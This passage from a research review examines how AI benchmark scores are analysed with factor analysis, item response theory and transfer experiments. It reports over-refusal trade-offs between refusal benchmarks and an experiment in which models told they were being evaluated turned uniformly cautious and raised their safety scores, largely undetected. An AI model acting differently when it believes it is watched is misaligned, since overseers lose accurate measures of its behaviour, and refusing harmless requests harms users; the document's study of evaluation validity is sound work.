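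This second argument has a weakness because the children who improved in training were not a random group, and a child who takes the training seriously may also try harder on the final test. Across the trials that Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed, gains in nonverbal ability were not significantly related to gains in working memory, although they should have been if one produced the other. *Cognitive Training*, a reply to a more optimistic article from 2019, argues that the true effects of different types of training vary little or not at all, so differences between their results may come from chance alone.

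Another objection is that the active control tasks, such as visual search or object tracking, might also improve reasoning, which would hide a real benefit of n-back training. This could be a problem in some trials, but it can't explain Redick's or Thompson's results, because in those trials the n-back group did no better than people who did not train at all.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that the trials were small and short. Studies with an 11% chance of detecting an effect provide weak evidence both for and against it. Most programs also lasted ten or fifteen hours, whereas COGITO found its small gain in reasoning after a hundred. Recent work has not resolved these problems. *Cogmed cognitive training for working memory* (2025), a systematic review of randomized trials of a commercial program in adults, took verbal and visuospatial working memory as its main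 outcomes, so it addresses near transfer more directly than any change in intelligence.

The evidence is strong against large gains in intelligence from a few weeks of training, but much weaker against small gains from several months of it. A trial comparing final scores would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain the size of COGITO's. Adjusting for initial scores would reduce that number, but each participant would still have to spend a hundred hours on either memory exercises or an equally tedious control task.

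## Reading constructs off benchmark scores across many models

Training trials are slow and expensive, so researchers more often look for constructs in the scores of many existing models on many benchmarks. Psychologists have analysed people's test scores this way since the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence. In 2026 several groups applied the same mathematics to safety benchmarks and reached different conclusions about how many constructs explain the scores.

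### From correlations to factors

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The correlation between two columns measures how far the two benchmarks agree about which models do better, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact opposition. Suppose four tests have these correlations across a large set of models (the numbers are invented):

| | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Honesty test 1 | Honesty test 2 |
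|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refusal test 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Honesty test 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Honesty test 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The tests form two pairs, but all four also have something in common.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It then finds further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here the first component is the average of the four tests, and it explains 65% of the variance. The second, which explains 25%, is the refusal scores minus the honesty scores.

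PCA only summarises the scores, whereas factor analysis assumes that latent factors produce them, along with an error specific to each test. Two tests that share a single factor should have a correlation equal to the product of their loadings on it. In the example, a refusal factor and an honesty factor, with loadings of about 0.89 and a correlation of 0.5 between them, reproduce the whole table. Two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8, and two tests of different kinds correlate at half of that, or 0.4. But a general factor with loadings of 0.77 on all four tests, plus a second factor with loadings of 0.45 on the refusal tests and −0.45 on the honesty tests, reproduces the table equally well. Analysts call switching between these descriptions rotation. They cannot tell from the scores which description is right, so they usually choose the one easiest to interpret.

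Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

Item response theory (IRT) works with single questions instead of total scores. In a common form, the probability that a model passes a question is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when the discrimination is 0.5. Software estimates all these quantities together from the record of passes and failures, and multidimensional versions give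 each model several abilities.

Because some passes count for more than others, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out. The formula also implies that more of the trait always makes success more likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) questions this for propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. More mathematical ability always helps a model solve equations, but a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

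### Capability behind the safety scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. (Ren also led the later work on MASK.) They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component explained 71% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated this score with safety benchmarks, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. Some of their results were:

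| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
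| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore train a larger model, see several of these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

One objection is that a benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure its construct. Capability may improve some kinds of safety, since a model that understands its task better should cause fewer accidents. ETHICS could be a valid test of moral knowledge even if moral knowledge grows with everything else a model knows. The correlation is better evidence about whether a higher score reflects any work specifically on safety.

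A low correlation with capability doesn't validate a benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that assigned scores at random would also correlate weakly with capability. Their sample of 26 models was also small. They called correlations below 0.40 low, but at that sample size an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7.

Their result on calibration shows another limit of the method, which is that a score can reflect one property when researchers compare models and another when they change one model. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated 0.96 with accuracy, so ranking models by it is nearly the same as ranking them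 by accuracy. But Ren and colleagues note that it may isolate calibration well enough when a researcher compares calibration techniques on a single model.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They describe the study as the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far. They collected one answer to each of 5,255 questions, scored it by the method each benchmark prescribes, and dropped questions that every model passed or every model failed. They then fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the eight ability estimates for the 134 chat models with complete data.

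One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three factors:

| Factor | Benchmark | What earns a pass | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
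| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Text-similarity score |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases |
| | Health-ORSC | Responding safely to health requests | Search for set phrases |

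HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89, so a developer who already uses one learns little from adding the other. OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with both (−0.77 and −0.67, respectively), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise an average of mostly refusal benchmarks by making a model refuse indiscriminately. Including OR-Bench-Hard in the average without reversing its scale doesn't give a clear measure, because much of the signal cancels out. After its scale was reversed, 25 selected questions could reproduce the ranking of models on the three-benchmark average with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

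The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the first two. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, while a separate analysis of the individual questions favoured two on a criterion that penalises complexity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. In a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say they "eyeballed" the factor names and that the names need more validation.

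The table gives some reasons to doubt the factor names. Do-Not-Answer rewards refusing harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd name for whatever it shares with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are the only two benchmarks in the suite that score answers by searching for set phrases. Their correlation of 0.58 may partly reflect how models word their refusals, which would be a method effect of the kind Campbell and Fiske warned about. Rescoring both sets of answers with a language model would be an easy check of this.

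The study also includes an experiment in which the researchers told individual models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. When the models applied this to every question, their estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of a pass from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. A statistical check for unlikely patterns of answers flagged at least 80% of the runs in which models became cautious only on certain questions, but only 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. A model that follows an instruction to be cautious everywhere looks much like a naturally strict model, and IRT gives both a higher ability estimate.

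### One benchmark, several abilities

Factor analysis of whole benchmarks assumes that each benchmark measures one thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with the answers of 81 models on a public leaderboard. Three of the four benchmarks they considered were useless for this because nearly every model passed nearly every question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the general point that tests correlate only when their questions vary enough in difficulty to distinguish members of the population.

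That left HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. Their best statistical model with a single ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%. One with a separate ability for each kind of request reached 77%. Ability on the copyright requests correlated only 0.45 with ability on the direct requests, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the AI model has memorised it.

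With the copyright questions removed, separating the other two kinds improved the predictions only from about 75% to 76%. One ability is therefore nearly enough to predict results on the rest of HarmBench, although the small improvement appeared in all five repetitions. The research institute Ai2 reports a similar mixture in WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless prompts. Results on the harmful prompts correlate with safety, while those on the harmless prompts correlate more with general reasoning.

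### A general factor of alignment

For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote or generated 904 scenarios that put a model under some pressure to misbehave, many with several turns of conversation. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses of 24 models from 1 to 5, and its scores had a 0.84 correlation with human scores on a sample of 50 scenarios.

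Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60% of the variance and the second only 8%. Petrova and Burden compare this general factor to general intelligence in people. Only self-preservation had a negative loading on the factor, and at −0.11 it is too close to zero to show a clear relation.

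They also cite the test's internal consistency, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, as support for a single construct. But alpha depends only on the number of behaviours and their average correlation, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence from the correlations. With 37 behaviours, an average correlation of only 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90.

Capability may explain the general factor. Across the 19 models with data, the factor correlated 0.72 with an index of general capability, so the two share about half their variance. With so few models, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 78%.

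The judge is another possible explanation. A single model marked all 37 behaviours, and it may have relied on a general impression of each response, as classmates seem to have done with each other in the 1930s ratings of honesty and courtesy. The judge and the human raters usually agreed on the mark but hardly agreed on the specific faults behind it (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Marks based largely on an overall impression would produce this pattern, but unclear definitions of the faults could also explain it.

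### Model size and the general factor of capability

The same dispute exists over capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 study that found three factors in 29 models and a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found a general factor, explaining 66% of the variance, in 591. Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect model size. To test this, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and compared three methods:

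- ordinary factor analysis, which ignores size
- observational scaling laws, which reduce the scores to a few principal components and use those to predict other scores
- a combined model, in which size influences several latent abilities and these influence the scores along an S-shaped curve, with some error

Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. In the combined model, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for size.

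The results don't quite support that explanation. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its largest factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore split when Kearns changed the scale of the scores, before size entered the model. The three factors in the combined model still correlate with size. Size clearly matters to these scores, but the number of large factors depended on the shape of the curve Kearns chose.

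Kearns then hid each task in turn and used the other 18 to predict the top fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for the scaling laws with principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Size alone did much worse than either, so patterns in scores seem to contain useful information that size does not.

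### Why one study finds one factor and another finds three

The results of the two safety studies are more alike than their conclusions. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study and 60% in Petrova and Burden's. Several of the researchers' decisions help explain why the first group kept three factors and the second kept one.

The choice of tests probably matters most. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used separate benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the trade-off between them appears as a negative correlation. Petrova and Burden gave full marks only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful. A model therefore loses marks for needless refusal within each behaviour, and the trade-off largely disappears from the correlations.

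The number of models also matters. With 24 models and 37 behaviours, random data alone can produce a first component that explains 14% of the variance, so a real second factor that explained 8% would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Rotation accounts for part of the difference too. Petrova and Burden interpreted the unrotated first principal component, which PCA constructs to explain as much variance as possible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rotated their factors and let them correlate. Their factors for refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so another analyst could describe them as one broad factor with two branches. How the models are prepared can also change which factors emerge, since researchers who gave every model the same training before each test found a single factor in capability scores.

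### Models as a sample

Standard statistics for factor analysis treat the test-takers as independent draws from a population, but language models are not independent. Of the 192 models in the largest safety study, 36 came from Alibaba and 88 from four developers, and two entries in the catalogue appeared to be the same model under different names. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 591. Kearns removed only models with missing results, so that sample of 4,395 is probably much less informative than the same number of independent models would be.

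Suppose 24 models come from eight families of three, and scores within a family correlate at 0.5. By a rule for clustered samples, they give about as much information about an average as 12 independent models would. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that this dependence extends to individual mistakes, since models that seem to have arisen from more similar processes tend to fail together more often.

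Kearns doubts that a "population" of models exists. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the IRT estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

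Shared training recipes are a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose honesty and refusal are unrelated both among careful developers' models and among careless developers' models. If the two groups are equally large and the careful developers' models average two standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all models is 0.5. Petrova and Burden found an average correlation close to this, and closed models scored well above open ones in their data. They acknowledge that developers who apply similar training to many goals could produce the general factor.

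Stewart and colleagues looked for effects of the developer on individual questions. They compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability and found 13 HarmBench questions on which they still differed. After they matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such question remained. Models with the same overall score had apparently had different mixtures of abilities. They caution that the matching may also have removed real differences between the companies, and they had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

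Even a perfect sample would show only how models differ from one another. Petrova and Burden suggest that, if alignment behaviours cohere, training on one may improve others. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the same correlations would appear if every developer had trained each behaviour separately and some had done more training on all of them. In the n-back trials, a correlation did not mean that training would transfer, since people who were better at n-back also scored higher on reasoning, but training on n-back did not raise reasoning scores.

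### The case for score patterns

The first argument for the method is that it can make benchmarks much shorter. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses, most of which do little to rank the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97–99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. Choosing questions this way helps most on very short tests. With 50 questions, a random selection predicted scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

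The method also works on closed models, because it needs only their answers. An outside researcher can include GPT, Claude and Gemini models in a factor analysis, but can fine-tune them only if and how their developers allow it.

Finally, latent abilities can predict scores that nobody has measured yet, as they did for Kearns's hidden tasks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) builds IRT into the formulas that forecast how performance grows with scale, to separate a model's ability from the peculiarities of the questions. Because such forecasts rely on correlations, they may fail when a developer changes how it trains models.

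Score patterns can also show which training experiments are worth running. If refusal strictness is a real trait, training a model to refuse the requests in SORRY-Bench should raise its HarmBench score, lower its OR-Bench-Hard score and leave its TruthfulQA score roughly unchanged. If the HarmBench score rises and the OR-Bench-Hard score doesn't fall, the trade-off between them comes from how developers currently train models and isn't a necessary feature of the models.

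## Training on one capability task and testing on the others

Researchers have run many transfer experiments with tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading, which have clear right answers and plentiful training data. They usually wanted to know which data to train on, but their results are also evidence of what the tests measure.

### How to build and read a transfer matrix

The experimenter chooses a base model and a list of tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each task, using the same settings and number of examples. The experimenter then tests every copy and the base model on all the tasks. To measure transfer from one task to another, the experimenter takes the second-task score of the copy trained on the first task and subtracts the base model's score, or preferably that of a matched control. Ten tasks require ten training runs and 110 test scores.

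In another version, each copy also trains briefly on the target task before the test. This is closer to measuring savings and shows every copy the kind of answer expected on the target task, but it requires a training run for every cell.

The diagonal of the matrix shows whether training on a task improved performance on that task. If it did not, the rest of the row is hard to interpret. A column with gains from nearly every source suggests that the target responds to something common to all the training, such as practice at giving answers that a program can read. Such columns are common. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which covers 11 languages and four benchmarks, reports that some targets consistently gained from diverse sources while others hardly changed. A pair or group of tasks is evidence of a particular shared construct only if the tasks improve each other more than these general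 effects would predict. If the average source raises a target's score by 20 points, a gain of 22 from one source is little reason to think the two tasks are related.

### From images to language

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, built a transfer matrix for 26 computer-vision tasks, such as finding edges and estimating depth. They trained a network on each task, froze it, and trained a small second network to do another task using the first network's internal representation. They used the same 4 million indoor images for every task, so that differences between images would not be mistaken for differences between tasks. Transfer was often stronger in one direction. For example, training on surface orientation helped with depth more than the reverse, even though orientation is easy to calculate from depth.

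In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) also measured transfer, using 33 language tasks and an early language model, BERT. They trained BERT on a source task and then on a target task, and reported the gain as a percentage of its score without the source training. With 1,000 examples per task, scores on question-answering tasks rose by 49% on average with the best other question-answering source for each target, and by 30% with the best word-labelling source. Typical transfer was lower, since these figures use only the best sources. Some results were hard to explain. For instance, training BERT to label parts of speech greatly improved its score on DROP, a question-answering test.

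*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) covers 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks and concludes that intermediate tasks requiring complex reasoning tend to help most. One such task was HellaSwag, in which a model reads about an event and picks the real continuation from four options, three of them machine-written. In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) removed the description of the event and trained a model on the four endings alone. The model could no longer reason about what would happen next, but it could still learn to spot machine-written text. Training on this version improved performance on the target tasks about as much as training on the original.

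Chang and Lu's experiment is an early example of matched control training. It suggests that commonsense reasoning did not transfer, but it does not establish what did. When they shuffled the words of the wrong endings, making those endings easier to spot, the training lowered the best scores on several targets. Part of the benefit was that fewer of the later training runs failed outright, which has little to do with any skill the tasks share.

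### Babbage and Davinci

An informal experiment compared two OpenAI models, the small Babbage and the much larger Davinci, on five mathematical tasks and three kinds of multiple-choice question. The experimenters trained each model on 200 examples of one task and then on 10 of another. They compared its score on the second task with the score of a copy trained on only those 10 examples.

The tasks seemed to fall into three groups: mathematics, trivia and translation. The translation questions had the same multiple-choice format as the trivia but formed their own group, so format alone probably does not explain the grouping. In both models, training on addition improved subtraction much more than the reverse. Training on almost any task improved answers to questions about faith, a column effect of the kind described above.

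Training on the first task usually raised Babbage's scores more than Davinci's, and the experimenters suggested that the ability to generalise grows more slowly with size than specific abilities do. A commenter objected that Davinci probably already did well on most of the tasks, so it had less room to improve. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples, so the 10 examples of the target may have taught Davinci most of what the other 200 could have. These objections seem to leave the question open. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite trend, that positive transfer increases with model size.

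### Nine adapters and ten tests

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained nine LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They trained each adapter on one dataset, usually with 10,000 examples, then ran it on ten tests of mathematics, coding, language understanding, sentiment and toxicity. The table below shows part of their results. The top row gives the model's accuracy without an adapter, in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

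| Trained on | GSM8K (word problems) | Goat (arithmetic) | Flipkart (sentiment of product reviews) | IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 6.4 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| MetaMath (word problems) | +35.2 | −1.0 | −17.5 | −1.8 |
| Goat | +3.6 | +18.3 | −5.7 | +1.6 |
| Magicoder (code) | +9.4 | +2.1 | +7.4 | −0.3 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | −0.5 | −0.4 | −57.7 | +2.1 |
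| Pile (toxicity) | +2.9 | +1.8 | +20.4 | −0.5 |
| Flipkart | +4.8 | −0.4 | +29.1 | +25.7 |
| Amazon (sentiment of product reviews) | +3.2 | +2.8 | −23.6 | +17.6 |
| IMDB | +3.0 | +0.6 | +22.0 | +40.0 |

A dataset's subject is a poor predictor of which tasks it will improve. Training on code raised the word-problem score by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic raised it by only 3.6, less than training on Flipkart reviews did. Training on word problems lowered the Flipkart score by 17.5 points. Training on Amazon reviews also made the model much worse at the Flipkart task, even though both datasets consist of product reviews.

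The IMDB column looks more like evidence of a construct, namely an ability to recognise sentiment. Of the eight other sources, only the two sentiment datasets raised the IMDB score by more than about two points. Those gains are convergent evidence for the ability, and the lack of similar gains from the other six sources is discriminant evidence.

However, the untrained model may have scored badly partly because it had not learned how to answer. Krishna and colleagues also tested a Llama model with a third as many parameters, with no extra training but with a few solved examples in its prompt. It scored 91.0% on Flipkart, 74.9% on IMDB and 14.1% on GSM8K, well above the larger untrained model on all three. With two examples in its prompt, the smaller model therefore scored almost as well on IMDB as the larger model did after training on 10,000 Flipkart reviews. The larger model could probably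 already recognise sentiment, and much of the transfer probably consisted of learning what sort of answer to give.

Some of the other changes seem to come from an adapter repeating one answer. The MNLI adapter scored 5.9% on Flipkart, where about 5% of reviews are neutral. "Neutral" is also one of the three answers in MNLI, so the adapter may have been labeling nearly every review neutral.

There is a similar clue in the results on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. The MetaMath and Goat adapters both scored exactly 44.55%, and the Amazon adapter scored 55.45%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the first two adapters gave one answer to every question and the Amazon adapter always gave the other. Taken at face value, the matrix would mean that training on Amazon reviews improves paraphrase recognition by nine points.

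### Label balance and output length

Label balance, the share of training examples with each answer, is a nuisance factor. In the Flipkart dataset, 81% of reviews are positive. Krishna and colleagues made a second version in which half the reviews were negative, and trained another adapter on it. Accuracy on IMDB was 77.15% after training on the original and 57.80% after training on the balanced version. Rebalancing the labels removed three-quarters of the transfer, although both adapters learned the same task from the same kind of reviews.

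Krishna and colleagues suggest that this happened because negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones. With more of them in the training data, the adapter may have learned to treat length as a sign of a complaint. It did label too many IMDB reviews negative. The effect of rebalancing on the toxicity test is unclear, because the paper gives the original adapter's score as 49.10% in one place and 39.10% in another. The balanced adapter scored 50.05%, about what guessing would achieve.

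Output length can have a similar effect. Answers in Goat are short, while those in MetaMath and Magicoder are much longer. A model that has learned to answer briefly may leave out the working that a word problem requires, and Krishna and colleagues think this helps explain why code training improved GSM8K performance more than arithmetic training did. Adapters trained to write longer answers often wrote somewhat longer answers on other tasks too. The explanation is plausible, but code training may also teach a model to break a problem into steps. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding written working to the Goat answers and training again. If the gain on GSM8K then matched the gain from code training, length would be the more likely cause.

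Another of the paper's experiments compared an adapter trained on deliberately mislabelled Amazon reviews with one trained on correct labels. They scored 48.8% and 48.7% on IMDB. These similar scores are weak evidence that correct labels hardly matter for transfer, because both adapters did worse than the untrained model, and the Amazon adapter in the main matrix scored 69.1% on the same test.

### Naming the components

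Krishna and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of the nine adapters, the untrained model, and the smaller model with examples in its prompt. The first four components explained about 75% of the variance, and the researchers named them reasoning, sentiment classification, natural language understanding, and arithmetic with large numbers.

With only 11 rows and ten tests, 75% is not impressive. The first four components would typically explain around 80% of the variance in a table of this size filled with normally distributed random numbers. Most columns also contain one very high score, from the adapter trained for that test, so a correlation between two columns can depend on one or two rows. MNLI appears in two versions, which would tend to form a component together whatever else was in the table.

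The components' names also fit their contents badly. Flipkart reviews belong to the "reasoning" group, while the "sentiment" group includes paraphrases and toxicity. Training on Amazon reviews lowered the Flipkart score by 23.6 points, while training on toxicity raised it by 20.4. If the second component were an ability to recognise sentiment, the Amazon training should have helped more than the toxicity training. The components summarise this table, but there is little reason to treat them as traits of the model.

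### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

Unlike training by imitation, reinforcement learning does not directly teach a model to copy the length or style of someone else's answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics usually helped other tasks, while training by imitation often harmed tasks that did not involve reasoning. Transfer between two tasks therefore depends on the training method as well as the tasks.

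Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Trained on | Maths (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
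| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Maths scores improved almost regardless of the training subject. Training on one of the other three subjects produced, on average, 82% of the gain from training on maths itself. For the logic and puzzle tests, the corresponding figures were only 11% and 12%. The logic test also consists of puzzles, about who is lying and who is telling the truth, but training on it improved scores on the puzzle test no more than training on maths did.

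Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found the same division with six subjects and two larger models. Maths, code and science improved with training on other subjects, while logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables mostly needed training on the subject itself. They suggest that the models' original training included far more maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring those abilities out. If so, the size of a gain reflects the model's familiarity with the task more than how closely two subjects are related.

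The researchers tried to rule out the simpler explanation that the models were only learning to follow instructions. They continued each run until accuracy levelled off and checked that a 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better, gave similar results. But they chose which version of each trained model to report by its average score across the target tasks, which tends to make transfer look larger.

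The science column in Yang and colleagues' matrix shows why such checks matter. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10%. Training on maths raised this to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. The gain probably came from the model giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read, so it is not evidence that the model had become better at science.

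Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same base model on the same number of maths problems and tested it on a subset of GPQA. It scored 43.4% both before and after training. This study therefore found no transfer from maths to science, whereas the other found nine points, most likely because the two studies obtained and scored the answers differently.

Yin and colleagues also provide the best evidence that some cross-subject gains are real. They trained one copy of the model on ordinary chat requests and rewarded it according to a second model's estimate of which answers people would prefer. Its MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. A copy trained on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, reached 79.8%. Better formatting cannot account for most of the chat-trained copy's gain. Before training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning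 but the wrong format, and the chat training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers.

The gain still does not show that chatting and mathematics share a specific ability, because every kind of reinforcement learning Yin and colleagues tried raised the maths score by a similar amount. The training may have improved something general, such as how carefully the model works through a problem. Maths training also added 24.4 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and chat training added 23.8. They report an error analysis only for maths, so formatting may have contributed more to the coding gains than to the maths gains.

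### When the results disagree

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 publicly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points on subjects the training had covered and fell by 3.19 on others. The results varied widely between models. Two models of different sizes from one series both gained at least 25 points on the subject they had trained on, but the smaller lost 23 points on other subjects and the larger gained 24.

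Format may also account for some of this. One model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% after training on finance. Guessing would score about 33%, so neither score is much evidence of how well the model reasons about medicine.

Hu and colleagues also trained separate copies of one small model on maths, code and knowledge-based questions, using 40,000 problems for each area. No copy improved significantly across the other two areas combined, though maths training did help with code. Maths training lowered accuracy on the other areas by 1.8 points in this model but raised it by 1.4 points in a different base model. Both changes were statistically significant, so the choice of base model can evidently change whether maths training helps or harms performance in other areas.

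The copy trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at knowledge-based tests and better at maths. The maths gain can hardly have come from a stronger ability to answer knowledge questions if the training did not strengthen that ability. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports a similar case, in which training on games improved algebra by 21.8% despite poor results on the games.

Studies even disagree on whether maths training helps with coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often reduced coding performance, contrary to Yin's and Hu's results. Problem difficulty may partly explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The second scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a difficult maths competition, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Two teams could therefore reach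 opposite conclusions about whether maths training helps with coding because one had filtered out the easy problems.

The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on maths and then science, it scored 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science. In the reverse order, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. A single figure for transfer between maths and science would not show that transfer depends on what the model learned before.

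### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but they can still raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen maths model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Other families of models improved little or got worse.

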